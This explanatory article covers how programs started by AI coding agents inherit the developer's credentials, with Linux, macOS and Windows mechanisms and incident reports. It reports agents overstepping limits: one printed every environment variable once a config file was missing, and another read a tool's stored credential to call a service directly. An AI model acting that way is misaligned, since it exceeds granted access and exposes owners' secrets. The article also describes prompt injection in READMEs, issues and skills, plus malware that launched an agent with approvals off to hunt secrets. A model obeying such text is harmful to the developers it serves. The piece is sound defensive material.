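# Security boundaries for credentials inherited by processes that AI agents start

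## Why does a program started by an AI agent receive the agent's credentials?

An AI agent does most of its work on a computer by starting other programs, such as test runners, package installers and tools that check what a company has deployed in the cloud. On Linux, macOS and Windows, each program receives a copy of the agent's environment variables by default. On a developer's machine, these often include passwords, tokens and keys, so a test runner can receive the key to a cloud account even if it never contacts the cloud provider.

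Engineers can limit this exposure with several controls, some stronger than others. A security boundary is a separation enforced by a component the attacker does not control, and code can cross it only if that component has a flaw. A hardening measure adds work for an attacker or removes easy routes, but does not create such a separation. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how an operating system starts programs, and most of the mechanisms involved are decades older than AI agents.

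### Processes, accounts and environments

A process is a running program. The operating system gives it its own memory, an identifying number, and an owner, which is the user account it runs under. On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, the owner is a numeric user ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks this user ID when the process tries to open a file or send a signal to another process. When one process starts another, the new one is its child process. A process's children, their children, and so on are its descendants, and they normally run under the same account as it does.

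Every process also has an environment, which the Linux manual page *environ(7)* defines as an array of strings, by convention in the form name=value. `LANG` sets a language, `PATH` lists the directories to search for programs, and `GITHUB_TOKEN` may hold an access token for the code-hosting service GitHub. The format has no field that marks an entry as secret or reserves it for one program, so the operating system treats a language setting and an access token alike.

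A credential is a password, token or key that lets whoever holds it act on a service. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of lecture slides, compares it to an access badge. The door reader accepts the badge as evidence of who is there, so a stranger who picks it up may pass as its owner. With many tokens, the service can check only the string itself, so it cannot tell whether the string came from the developer or from a test script that found it in its environment.

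An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model only produces text that names a command. The harness, an ordinary program, starts the process and returns the result to the model. The harness itself runs as a process under the developer's account. If the developer launched it from a terminal, it already has a copy of the environment of the shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands.

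### How a new process gets its environment

Unix-like systems traditionally start a program in two steps. First, the parent process calls `fork`, which creates a child process as a copy of the parent. According to the manual page *fork(2)*, the two then have separate memory with the same content, and later writes by one do not affect the other. That memory includes the environment, so the child has every credential the parent had at that moment, and deleting a variable in the parent later does not remove it from the child.

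At this point the child is still running the parent's code. The second step, `execve`, replaces that code with the new program. The call takes the program's path, a list of arguments and a list of environment strings. Ubuntu's *execve* manual page warns against describing this as starting a new process, because the process and its number stay the same and only the program changes. The new program starts with freshly initialised memory, so the environment that `fork` copied is lost with the old memory. The new program receives only the environment strings that the caller passes to `execve`. The kernel does not require the caller to pass the old environment, and the example program in the manual passes an empty one.

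The process keeps its real user ID after the call, and its open files stay open unless the programmer has marked them to close. A child with an empty environment therefore still runs as the same user, with that account's access, and may still have an open file with a key in it.

Windows starts a new process with a single call, `CreateProcess`. One of its parameters is a pointer to an environment block, again a series of name=value strings. If the caller leaves the pointer empty, the new process uses the caller's environment, as Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)* explains. The new process also runs in the caller's security context, which means roughly the same account with the same rights. To give it a different environment, the caller builds another block and passes a pointer to that block. Microsoft's *Environment Variables* describes this procedure and states that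 inheritance is the default.

A Microsoft blog post (2015) describes the child's copy of the environment as a snapshot. A user who changes a variable in the control panel and then opens a new command prompt may still see the old value, because the prompt copied its environment from a parent that had not picked up the change. Similarly, when someone replaces a credential during a working session, processes that are already running keep the old string until they exit or change it themselves.

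Windows has one documented exception to inheritance. A child process that runs with administrator rights does not get the environment of a parent without those rights (Microsoft, *Why don't elevated processes inherit their environment variables from their non-elevated parent?*, 2013). Ordinary test and build commands seldom start such a process.

Few programmers call `execve` or `CreateProcess` directly. They use a library, and the common libraries fill in the current environment when the programmer names none:

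- Node.js' *Child process* documentation gives the current process's environment as the default for all four of its main functions for starting a process (Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser).
- The standard library of the programming language Go does the same when the programmer leaves the `Env` field unset.
- Python's documentation, which a developer quotes in Python-Dev's *Issue 13524* thread, describes inheritance as the default and adds that a programmer who supplies a list replaces the inherited one entirely.

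Passing the parent's environment to a child process is common but not universal. Doekes's *python / twisted / exec environment* shows that Twisted, a networking library for Python, passes an empty environment unless the programmer requests the parent's.

A harness developer could change this default with one extra parameter, but programs need some of the environment variables they inherit. Dower (2019), writing on Python's issue tracker, observed that a child process with none of the usual variables will probably fail to start, and that people generally copy the current environment and add to it. This is sensible engineering, but it also passes on credentials that nobody decided to share. For example, a programmer who only wants to give the child `PATH` and one new variable also gives it any cloud key in the environment.

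### Why credentials are in the environment at all

Credentials are kept in environment variables largely for convenience. A program in nearly any language can read a variable by name in one line, without having to locate a file or answer a prompt. A variable can also hold a complete private key, which is far smaller than Linux's limit of 32 memory pages for a single environment string (128 kB with 4 kB pages).

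Passing credentials through the environment also has security advantages. It keeps them out of source code, which people share, and out of command arguments, which show up in process listings. The usual alternative is a temporary file, but UT Austin points out that if the script crashes before deleting the file, the plaintext remains on disk, whereas an environment disappears with the processes that hold it. This is a good reason to put a credential in the environment of one named command, as UT Austin recommends in its slides, but not to put every credential in the environment of every command.

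Yet the second arrangement is common. When a shell opens, it reads start-up scripts that can add variables to the environment. The undated blog essay *Your coding agent has your keys* lists cloud keys, GitHub tokens, database addresses and deployment credentials among the variables developers export there. The essay says everyone does this. It has no survey to support the claim, but few people who have worked on a software team will find it implausible. Each new terminal then has all of these credentials, and so does any program the developer starts from it. In a small example from the slides, a tool that converts PDF files needs a key for Google's Gemini models. Because the developer keeps three keys in one bundle, the tool also gets a GitHub token and a token for the teaching platform Canvas.

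Agents that run on a vendor's machines don't have a start-up script from the developer's laptop, but they may also receive credentials through environment variables. According to the *Environment Variables* page for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, Kiro encrypts users' secrets in storage and then exposes them as environment variables in an isolated sandbox while a task runs. The encryption protects the stored copy, but commands in the sandbox receive the secrets in plaintext. The page warns that the agent may leak them through code changes, logs or external requests, and advises users to supply only the secrets the task needs.

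### The programs an agent starts

A harness that runs a shell command often starts a shell first, which then starts the program, so even a one-word command may produce two processes, each with a copy of the credentials. Test runners commonly divide their work among several more processes. Package installers fetch code written by strangers and often run scripts that come with it. UT Austin also lists compilers, project scripts and any command that an error message suggests.

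The harness also starts two kinds of child process that are less visible to the user. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as after each file edit. Local tool servers are programs that the harness starts on the same machine to give the model more tools, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Some current agents filter the environment variables before they start a command, so whether any of these children gets the complete environment depends on the harness. Without a filter, the libraries' default applies at every level, and each child passes its environment to its own children.

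A small example, purely illustrative, gives a sense of scale. A developer's shell exports five credentials, among them a cloud key and a GitHub token. The developer starts an agent from that shell. The agent runs the project's test suite, which takes 30 processes in all, and then `terraform plan`. Terraform is a tool that manages cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, and its `plan` command works out what would have to change for the real infrastructure to match the description. It starts two provider plugins, separate programs that talk to the cloud services, which makes 3 processes. With full inheritance the agent's descendants receive

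5 credentials × (30 + 3) processes = 165 copies.

The shell and the harness hold their own copies on top of that. Of the 165, the test suite accounts for 150.

This figure counts copies and does not measure risk, which depends much more on which programs run and who had a say in choosing them. A single process that reads its environment and sends the contents to an outsider is enough to cause a loss, even if a hundred others never read theirs and do no harm. The copies contain only five distinct values, so revoking five credentials invalidates all of them, and many of the processes will have exited before others start. The count is useful for comparing designs because it shows how widely each one spreads the same secrets.

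### What changes when a model chooses the commands

Inheritance worked the same way when developers typed every command themselves, so a malicious package in the test suite would have received the five credentials then too. It still can, and improving the model's judgement about suspicious text will not prevent this if there is good reason to run the tests.

An agent changes how commands are chosen. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, contrasts traditional software, whose sequence of steps a developer has largely fixed in advance, with agents, which decide their steps at run time based on the task and the material they read. Some of that material comes from people the developer doesn't know, and it can contain prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction. The survey calls prompt injection indirect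 when the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text somewhere the agent will later read.

A coding agent has many such places. *Your coding agent has your keys* lists fetched web pages with hidden text, instruction files inside a cloned repository, the body of a GitHub issue, the README of a dependency, and the output of a compromised tool server. None of these has to contain a working program, because the agent can already run commands and the attacker only has to supply a sentence. Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off in which the more freely an agent can arrange its own steps, the more room an attacker has to redirect them. Designers cannot simply remove this freedom, because an agent whose steps are all fixed in advance is a script, and people adopted agents for work that scripts could not do.

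Ambient authority, an older idea from computer security, helps explain why a redirected agent can do so much damage. It is power that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for a particular task. Unix file permissions work this way. They check users and groups but, in the essay's words, "do not check intent", so the developer's agent can open the same files as the developer's editor.

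The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that has some authority and is led to use it by someone who doesn't. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the system's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so every permission check passed and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the system's operators and the user, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file.

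An agent with inherited credentials is in a similar position. It acts with the authority of the developer's account and environment, but the request can come from a stranger's README. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because text that reaches a model can change which action it takes, while the compiler's user could influence only a file name and the code stayed fixed.

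File permissions under a shared account are ambient by design, and a parent process cannot easily lend a child the right to open one file. A token is a string, so a parent can pass it to one child for one task and leave it out of the environment it gives the next. A harness that copies its whole environment into every command gives up that control and makes the token ambient authority too. Terraform's plugins and the 30 test processes then all hold the cloud key because they descend from a shell that had it.

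## How do inherited credentials get out in practice?

Process exposure and context exposure are easy to confuse, but a control that prevents one may not prevent the other. In process exposure, a program that has no use for a credential can read it, as each of the 30 test processes in the earlier example could. In context exposure, the credential has become part of the model's context, the text that the harness sends to the model to get the next step.

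### Process exposure and context exposure

In the example, the agent's descendant processes received 165 credential copies, but the model's context may have contained none. A test runner that inherits a cloud key normally doesn't need to print it. The copy stays in the process's memory unless the program sends or writes it somewhere.

Context exposure starts when a credential appears in text that the harness passes on, such as a user's prompt or a command's output. The harness adds the text to the conversation and sends it to the model's provider, usually again at each later step. Many harnesses also save a transcript on disk. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), an article about GitGuardian's secret scanner, warns that a secret in an AI workflow may reach the provider and end up in logs or caches. These copies outlive the process, so the developer has to replace the credential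 at the service that issued it.

A model can copy credentials from its context into the files and commands it writes. They can therefore leak even if the provider, which already receives the company's source code, has no interest in stealing them. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, describes a leak without an attacker, in which an agent reads a configuration file to find a key's name and the live value then turns up in a generated file, a test or a commit. Prompt injection later in the same session can also lead the model to send out a credential already in its context.

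The remedy also depends on where the credential was before it got out. If a child process inherited it, the harness could have left it out of the child's environment. If it was in a file, emptying the environment would not have protected it, and someone has to move the file or restrict access to it. If the model typed it into a command, it was already in the model's context, and the harness may also have saved the command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in published copies of the file where the coding agent Claude Code keeps approved commands.

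There is no base rate for credential theft per agent session. Many of the accounts that follow come from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial reason to publish alarming cases. The nearest available figure is for secrets leaked in code commits. *Secrets in AI generated code*, a page by the security vendor Endor Labs, quotes GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. A leaked secret has not necessarily been stolen, and people who use Claude Code may work on different kinds of projects from those who don't.

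### The agent prints its environment during ordinary work

In November 2026 NordLayer, a network-security company, described a credential leak through a coding assistant. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions were for the assistant to take an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a configuration file that also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an external AI service.

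The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It printed all the environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords and tokens. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The credentials in the 10 sessions came from a file, so filtering the environment would not have protected them. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have protected the others, because the task needed only that token. The later dump did involve inherited credentials, and the same command would have printed little of value in a filtered environment.

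The published account describes no attack on the company, and TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords. The evidence comes from NordLayer's own monitoring product and concerns an unnamed customer, so it is hard to check. But the sequence is plausible. The assistant needed a token, the instructions pointed to a file with several others in it, and the harness passed on everything the command printed. Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, told TechRadar that agents don't retain rules between sessions and sometimes break an explicit instruction. A warning in one session is therefore a weak safeguard for the next.

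A small test by the developer Roleke produced similar behaviour under more controlled conditions. Roleke placed realistic secrets in six projects, ran coding agents on them in containers, and recorded every message to the model providers through a proxy. One prompt asked the agents to look around the codebase and help with configuration. Every agent sent at least one secret from each project on each run. The prompt makes an agent very likely to open configuration files, so the result shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use, but it does show that an ordinary request can cause context exposure without any hostile text.

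### A tool's output carries the credential into the context

An agent can receive a credential without asking for it if a program it runs prints one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions for a model, often with scripts for it to run. Skills commonly run on the user's machine with the same access as the agent, including access to its environment variables.

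The researchers took a snapshot of 170,226 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container and recorded its network traffic, file writes and printed output.

Each container held mock credentials with a unique marker, so the researchers could trace a leak to a particular skill. They supplied these credentials as environment variables, in configuration files and, where a skill's documentation called for it, as arguments. The runs flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers compared each flagged skill's behavior with its documentation and confirmed a problem in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious.

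The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, which the researchers sorted into ten patterns. Six patterns cover deliberate attacks, with 337 issues. Most of those involved remote control of the user's machine or disguised code. The other four cover carelessness:

| Pattern | Where the credential appeared | Issues | Share of the 1,371 careless issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, service responses | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
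| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command arguments, process parameters, URLs | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Credentials most often get out through printed output because an agent's harness captures that output and adds it to the model's context. A developer who prints a token while debugging a script expects it to appear only in a terminal. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed both the access token and the refresh token it received at login. Debug and log output accounts for 73.5% of the 1,371 careless issues and 59% of all 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues at one point misstate the 73.5% as a share of all issues.

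These numbers cover more than inherited credentials. The Google tokens came from a login, and a hardcoded key usually belongs to the skill's author and doesn't come from the user's environment. The results don't divide the leaks by how the mock credential reached the skill, so they don't show how many a filtered environment would have stopped. The study also counts skills on one marketplace, regardless of popularity, rather than sessions in which people used them. The paper notes that its code analysis followed credentials only within single functions, and only in Python and JavaScript, so it may have missed some leaks.

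For this route, Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from output before the model receives it. Help Net Security explains that GitGuardian's scanner can block a prompt or a command in advance, but only notifies the user when it finds a secret in a tool's output. A filter inside the harness could act earlier, but it would still miss passwords that look like ordinary words, and it would not stop a program from sending the credential over the network itself.

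### A malicious dependency reads its own environment

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of litellm to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Litellm is a library for calling models from many providers. An engineer at FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, received one of the versions within minutes. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is a first-hand account.

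The engineer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor automatically started a local tool server through `uvx`, a utility that downloads a Python program's dependencies and runs it. The server's developers had not specified a version of litellm, so `uvx` fetched the newest. That release contained malware in a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program doesn't use litellm. The malware launched another Python process, which ran the file again and launched another, until the machine froze with about 11,000 processes. Without this bug, the engineer might not have noticed the infection. Neither the model nor prompt injection played any part in it.

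FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware ran commands to print the environment variables and copied SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files (text files of name=value settings), shell history and database passwords. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a domain made to resemble the project's own. A separate analysis by Datadog Security Labs also lists environment variables and files among the targets. A harness that gave the tool server only the variables it needed would have kept the inherited credentials out of the stolen data, but the malware could still have read the files.

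LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' account, reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes but reported minimal damage, and a download does not establish that anyone lost a credential. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in the automated pipeline that tests and publishes their software. Reports of the wider Trivy compromise suggest that stolen credentials gave the attacker access to litellm's publishing pipeline. If so, credentials from one project's pipeline helped the attacker reach the machines of another project's users.

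Attackers were stealing credentials from environment variables before coding agents existed. In 2021 an attacker altered a script that Codecov, a test-coverage company, supplied for build pipelines, and pipelines that ran it sent their environment variables to an outside server. More recent malware searches more widely. Mini Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading package malware from 2026, targets more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, according to Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*.

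According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's `agent-framework` package on 17 November 2026. The code collected environment variables whose names contained strings such as TOKEN, SECRET or AWS. It then read the environments of up to 300 other processes and copied credential files for several developer tools. Filtering the infected program's environment would not protect a key held by another process that the program could read.

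The same code also asked cloud services for new tokens, which would not have been stored in any variable or file before. The security company StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempted the requests and that nobody had confirmed a service granted one. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request such tokens is itself a credential. Replacing every stored password during the clean-up would not cancel any token that a service had already issued.

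In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, ran a script when installed. The script looked for a coding agent and, if it found one, started it with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script was the parent process and the agent its child, so no rule about what an agent passes to its children could have helped. Docker cites GitGuardian's count of 2,349 distinct stolen secrets in 1,079 repositories, with more than 1,100 still valid when GitGuardian checked.

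### A project file or an issue steers the agent

An agent in a build pipeline may have to read issues and proposed code changes from strangers while its job has a token for publishing software. An attacker can target that token through the text of an issue or a project setting, without using a malicious package.

Chen and colleagues planted an instruction to reveal the key in material that a skill would normally read, such as a web page. Of the 520 affected skills, 283 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in the ordinary runs, but leaked in at least one of three runs with the planted text. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 skills leak during normal execution. Designers should treat hostile input as a large part of the problem. The test used developer-style containers and mock credentials, so it shows that planted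 text can cause a leak, but not how often this happens in real pipelines.

A project can also run code before the model has read anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens when a developer opens a repository in a coding agent and confirms that they trust it. OpenAI's Codex asks for a separate review of hooks, but that review doesn't cover local tool servers, which a project's configuration can also define. A server's definition names a program to start, so it can run code just as a hook can. In Datadog's test, Codex started the server as soon as the project was open and trusted, before the first prompt.

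Datadog found a related weakness in Claude Code. Project settings could change the environment variables that Claude Code used for itself and its child processes, including the list of directories to search for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup to gather information about the repository, and in Datadog's test it ran a program from the repository instead. Neither route required a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

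These tests showed that code ran, but they did not include stealing a credential. Inherited credentials would be at risk, since a server definition for Codex can name variables to forward from Codex's own process. A list of permitted variables gives little protection if the list comes from an untrusted project. Credential files under the same account would also be at risk. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to open unfamiliar repositories in disposable environments without sensitive credentials, which is sensible even though the company also sells a monitoring product for coding agents.

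Attackers already exploit this kind of trust. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects, and the editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Datadog's tests covered agents on a developer's machine. In a pipeline, usually nobody is present to decide whether to trust a project, so whoever configured the job has in effect decided in advance for every later change.

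A pipeline can leak credentials even without an agent, as happened in an attack on TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's finding that the attackers combined a workflow trigger for outside contributions with a poisoned cache of files that the pipeline reuses between runs. Their code then extracted a short-lived token from the memory of the process that ran the job. The incident affected 84 versions of 42 packages.

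In the TanStack incident, the attackers took a token that the pipeline had obtained during the run, reading it from another process's memory. TanStack stated that the attackers stole no npm tokens, the long-lived credentials for publishing JavaScript packages. A clean environment for the attackers' code would not have stopped them, because that code could still read the memory of the process that held the token.

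## What can another process under the same user account reach?

On most personal computers, a process can reach nearly everything the user's other programs can. The malicious `agent-framework` releases relied on this when they read other processes' environments. A same-user process is any process running under the same operating-system account as the agent, including the developer's editor and browser, the harness, and each of the 30 test processes in the earlier example.

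### The same-user threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can already do and what the designer wants to protect. In the same-user threat model, the attacker already has code running under the developer's account and wants the credentials that other programs under that account hold. The attacker has no administrator rights and knows of no flaw in the operating system.

A malicious package can run an attacker's code under the user's account as soon as it is installed, but an agent can also be tricked into running such code. UT Austin's slides describe a June 2026 demonstration in which the security group 0DIN asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent followed an ordinary error message's instruction to run a setup command. The setup script then fetched text from an internet address record that the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker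 a remote shell under the developer's account, even though the malicious command had never appeared in the repository.

File permissions offer little protection once an attacker has a shell running under the user's account, because the kernel compares user IDs and the shell's ID matches the file owner's. Developers often set a credential file to mode 0600, which lets only its owner read or write it. This keeps out other accounts, but not the agent or any other process running under the owner's account.

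Encrypting a credential file adds little protection if the key is in the same account. Slides from UT Austin recommend keeping credentials in files encrypted with the tools SOPS and age, and using a wrapper that decrypts one file for one named command and checks which directory the request comes from. The slides call this check a guardrail, because any code that can read the age key can decrypt the file without the wrapper. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) makes the more general point that a user's other programs can undo anything a program does to hide a secret from that user. For example, malware in the account can take a browser's saved passwords from memory, or decrypt the stored copies with the user's own key.

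The three main desktop systems differ in how much access they allow by default. The table applies to an ordinary login session with no sandbox, where the target program runs without administrator rights.

| What the process tries to reach | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another process's starting environment | Usually yes | Often yes, but not for programs that the system protects | Usually yes, because it is part of the process's memory |
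| Another process's memory | With Yama's default setting, only that of its own descendants; without Yama, usually yes | Only with permission to debug, and not for hardened programs unless their signature allows it | Usually yes |
| Credential files in the home directory | Yes | Yes for most, though some folders, such as Documents, need the user's consent | Yes |
| The system keychain | Usually yes, once the user has unlocked it | Yes if the item's access list includes the program; otherwise the user gets a prompt | Usually yes |
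| The SSH agent | Can use the keys but not copy them | Can use the keys but not copy them | Can use the keys but not copy them |
| Configuration that decides what runs next | Can change it | Can change most of it | Can change most of it |

An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI agents, that keeps a developer's private keys for logging in to servers. Other programs contact it through a local socket, a connection point on the same machine, and it signs login requests for them. A same-user process can therefore log in as the developer while the SSH agent is running, but it can't copy the key for later use. Some SSH agents can require the user to confirm each signature. *Your coding agent has your keys* recommends using a password manager as the SSH agent, because the developer has to unlock it first. Docker's socket is more dangerous because the Docker service normally runs with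 administrator rights, so a process that can give it commands effectively has those rights too.

An attacker who can write to configuration files can reach credentials that the compromised process did not inherit. A test process that started with an empty environment can still add a line to the shell's start-up script, and the next terminal will run that line with every credential the script exports. A same-user process can also rewrite the rules of a tool meant to protect credentials if the tool reads them from a file in the developer's home directory.

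### Who may read a process's environment on Linux

Linux presents information about each running process as files in a directory named after the process's number. One of them, `/proc/PID/environ`, contains the environment that the process received when its current program started. According to Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the kernel decides whether another process may read this file in six steps:

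1. It allows access if the reader and the target are threads of the same process.
2. Otherwise it takes the reader's filesystem user ID and group ID, which are almost always the same as the reader's effective IDs.
3. It refuses unless the target's real, effective and saved user IDs all match the reader's user ID, and the target's three group IDs all match the reader's group ID.
4. It refuses if the target's "dumpable" attribute has any value other than 1.
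5. It consults the installed security modules. The standard one refuses unless both processes are in the same user namespace and the reader has every capability that the target is permitted to have.
6. It allows access if no step has refused it.

A capability is one of the administrator's powers. A user namespace is a partition of the system with its own user IDs and capabilities, and containers often use one. A reading process with the `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` capability in the target's user namespace passes the ID, dumpable and standard-module checks even if it would otherwise fail them.

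Two ordinary programs that a developer starts from the same terminal normally pass all of these checks. If the developer starts a harness from a shell with exported credentials, any test process can therefore read them from the harness's own `environ` file, even if the harness gives the test suite an empty environment.

The harness can't fix this by deleting the variables after it starts. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) explains that `/proc/<pid>/environ` shows the initial environment and does not reflect later changes made through the usual functions. A process can change which part of its memory the file refers to, but this takes a special system call that ordinary programs have no reason to make. Starting the harness without the credentials is simpler.

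A credential that the harness fetches after it has started doesn't appear in the harness's file. But if the harness passes it to `terraform plan` as an environment variable, the credential appears in Terraform's file, where other processes under the same user account can read it until Terraform exits.

### Why Yama does not stop the read

Reading another process's memory normally requires a stricter check than reading its `environ` file. Since version 2.6.27, Linux has distinguished read access from attach access, which covers more dangerous operations such as connecting a debugger that can inspect and change a running program.

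Yama is an optional kernel module that restricts attach access. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* says it addresses a weakness in Linux: a user's processes can examine the memory of that user's other processes. An attacker who takes over a chat program, for example, could attach to the browser or an SSH session and extract more credentials. An administrator can choose one of four settings:

- 0 adds no restriction.
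- 1, the default, lets a process attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named another process as its debugger. Firefox and Chromium do this for their crash handlers.
- 2 allows only processes with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` to attach.
- 3 allows no process to attach, and nobody can change it until the machine restarts.

Reading `/proc/PID/environ` needs only read access, which Yama does not restrict at any setting. At setting 3, even an administrator cannot attach a debugger to the harness, but a test script can still read the harness's starting environment.

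Yama affects where a program should keep a credential. With Yama's default setting, a test process can't attach to the harness that started it or to an unrelated program. A credential that a launcher fetches after it starts and keeps only in memory is therefore harder to steal than one in its starting environment. The harness can still attach to any command it starts. An attacker who can edit the start-up script can also become the parent of the next program the developer runs, and then attach to it.

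A process that moves into a new user namespace to sandbox itself loses most of Yama's protection from processes outside. According to the manual, a process in the parent namespace has every capability in the new one if its user ID matches the creator's. A process inside the namespace normally has no such capabilities over processes outside, and the standard security module blocks it from reading their environments. The sandbox can therefore protect the developer's other programs from the agent while leaving the agent more exposed to them.

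### Why the "non-dumpable" setting is lost

A program can mark itself as non-dumpable, which stops the kernel from writing the program's memory to disk if it crashes. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE* (2026) says that debuggers also cannot attach to a non-dumpable process. The fourth step of the access check prevents ordinary same-user processes from reading its `environ` file. The standard SSH agent uses this setting to protect the keys in its memory.

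A non-dumpable launcher can protect the cloud key it fetches, but the key loses that protection when the launcher starts Terraform. Ubuntu's manual page states that `execve` sets the dumpable attribute back to 1. The exceptions are programs that run with another account's identity or with extra capabilities, and Terraform is not normally one of them.

`execve` resets the attribute because the attribute describes a process's memory, which `execve` replaces. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, explains in a kernel patch forwarded by Canepa (2026) in *ptrace* that the attribute concerns the "memory image" and makes no sense without one. To stay protected, Terraform would have to set the attribute itself after it starts, and another process could still read its environment in the short time before it did so.

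Protecting the launcher's memory in this way can still be useful, but another process under the same user account may not need to read that memory if it can run the launcher and request the credential.

### Code signing and the keychain on macOS

macOS comes closest of the three systems to separating one user's programs from each other, because some of its checks consider which program is asking as well as which account. They depend on code signing. A developer signs a program with a cryptographic key, and macOS can then check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature can also contain entitlements, which are permissions for particular operations.

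A developer can turn on the hardened runtime when signing a program. This prevents other programs from loading code into it through environment variables or attaching a debugger to it, unless the signed program's entitlements allow them to. Apple requires the hardened runtime for programs that it notarises, which involves scanning them for malware before they are distributed outside its App Store. Many command-line tools don't have the hardened runtime, particularly those that developers compile themselves or install through a package manager.

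The macOS keychain is an encrypted store for passwords and keys. In the traditional login keychain, each item has a list of programs that may read it without the user being asked, which usually initially includes the program that created the item. When any other program requests the item, macOS asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or always allow it. macOS recognises the listed programs by their signatures, so the list is a form of binary pinning.

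A keychain item's access list protects it well when one signed application stores and reads it, but less well when command-line programs do. A Python script runs inside the Python interpreter, so macOS checks the interpreter's signature, and a user who always allows Python has allowed every Python script. Apple also supplies a command-line tool for reading the keychain. If an item's access list includes that tool, any process under the same user account can use it to read the item without a prompt.

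In March 2026, the developer Polencic described an agent that was using a command-line tool for an online service and needed a feature the tool lacked. The agent found the credential the tool had stored and called the service directly. Polencic then moved credentials to the keychain, but this produced so many prompts that he settled for a compromise.

This is one developer's experience, but it is useful because no attacker was involved. The tool limited the agent only because a feature hadn't been written. The agent could read the credential, which allowed more than the tool did. Narrower permissions on the credential, enforced by the service, would have limited the agent whichever program it used.

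With the keychain, a program had to get past a prompt before it could read a credential. But an agent may run dozens of commands in a session, and a person who has to answer a prompt each time will be tempted to choose "always allow". Each such answer lets one more program read the item without a prompt.

### When a control counts as a security boundary

Windows also has a credential store, and it can encrypt a file so that only one user can decrypt it. Both features protect against other accounts, but by design, a program running as the user can generally get the decrypted value from Windows.

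Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide which reported weaknesses in Windows to fix with a security update. By its definition, a security boundary logically separates domains that it trusts to different degrees, so that the code and data of one are kept apart from those of another. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if a weakness violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

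Microsoft's list of security boundaries includes one between users and one between processes. One user must not be able to access or change another user's code and data without authorisation, and an "unauthorized" process cannot access another process's code or data. But Windows normally authorises a user's processes to open that user's other processes, so a test script that reads the harness's memory with those rights has not crossed the process boundary.

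Microsoft lists other protections as defence in depth, which means they help but have known limits. One is User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes. Another is Protected Process Light, which is meant to stop ordinary processes from opening a protected one, even under the same account. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update for a bypass of either. It also treats a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one.

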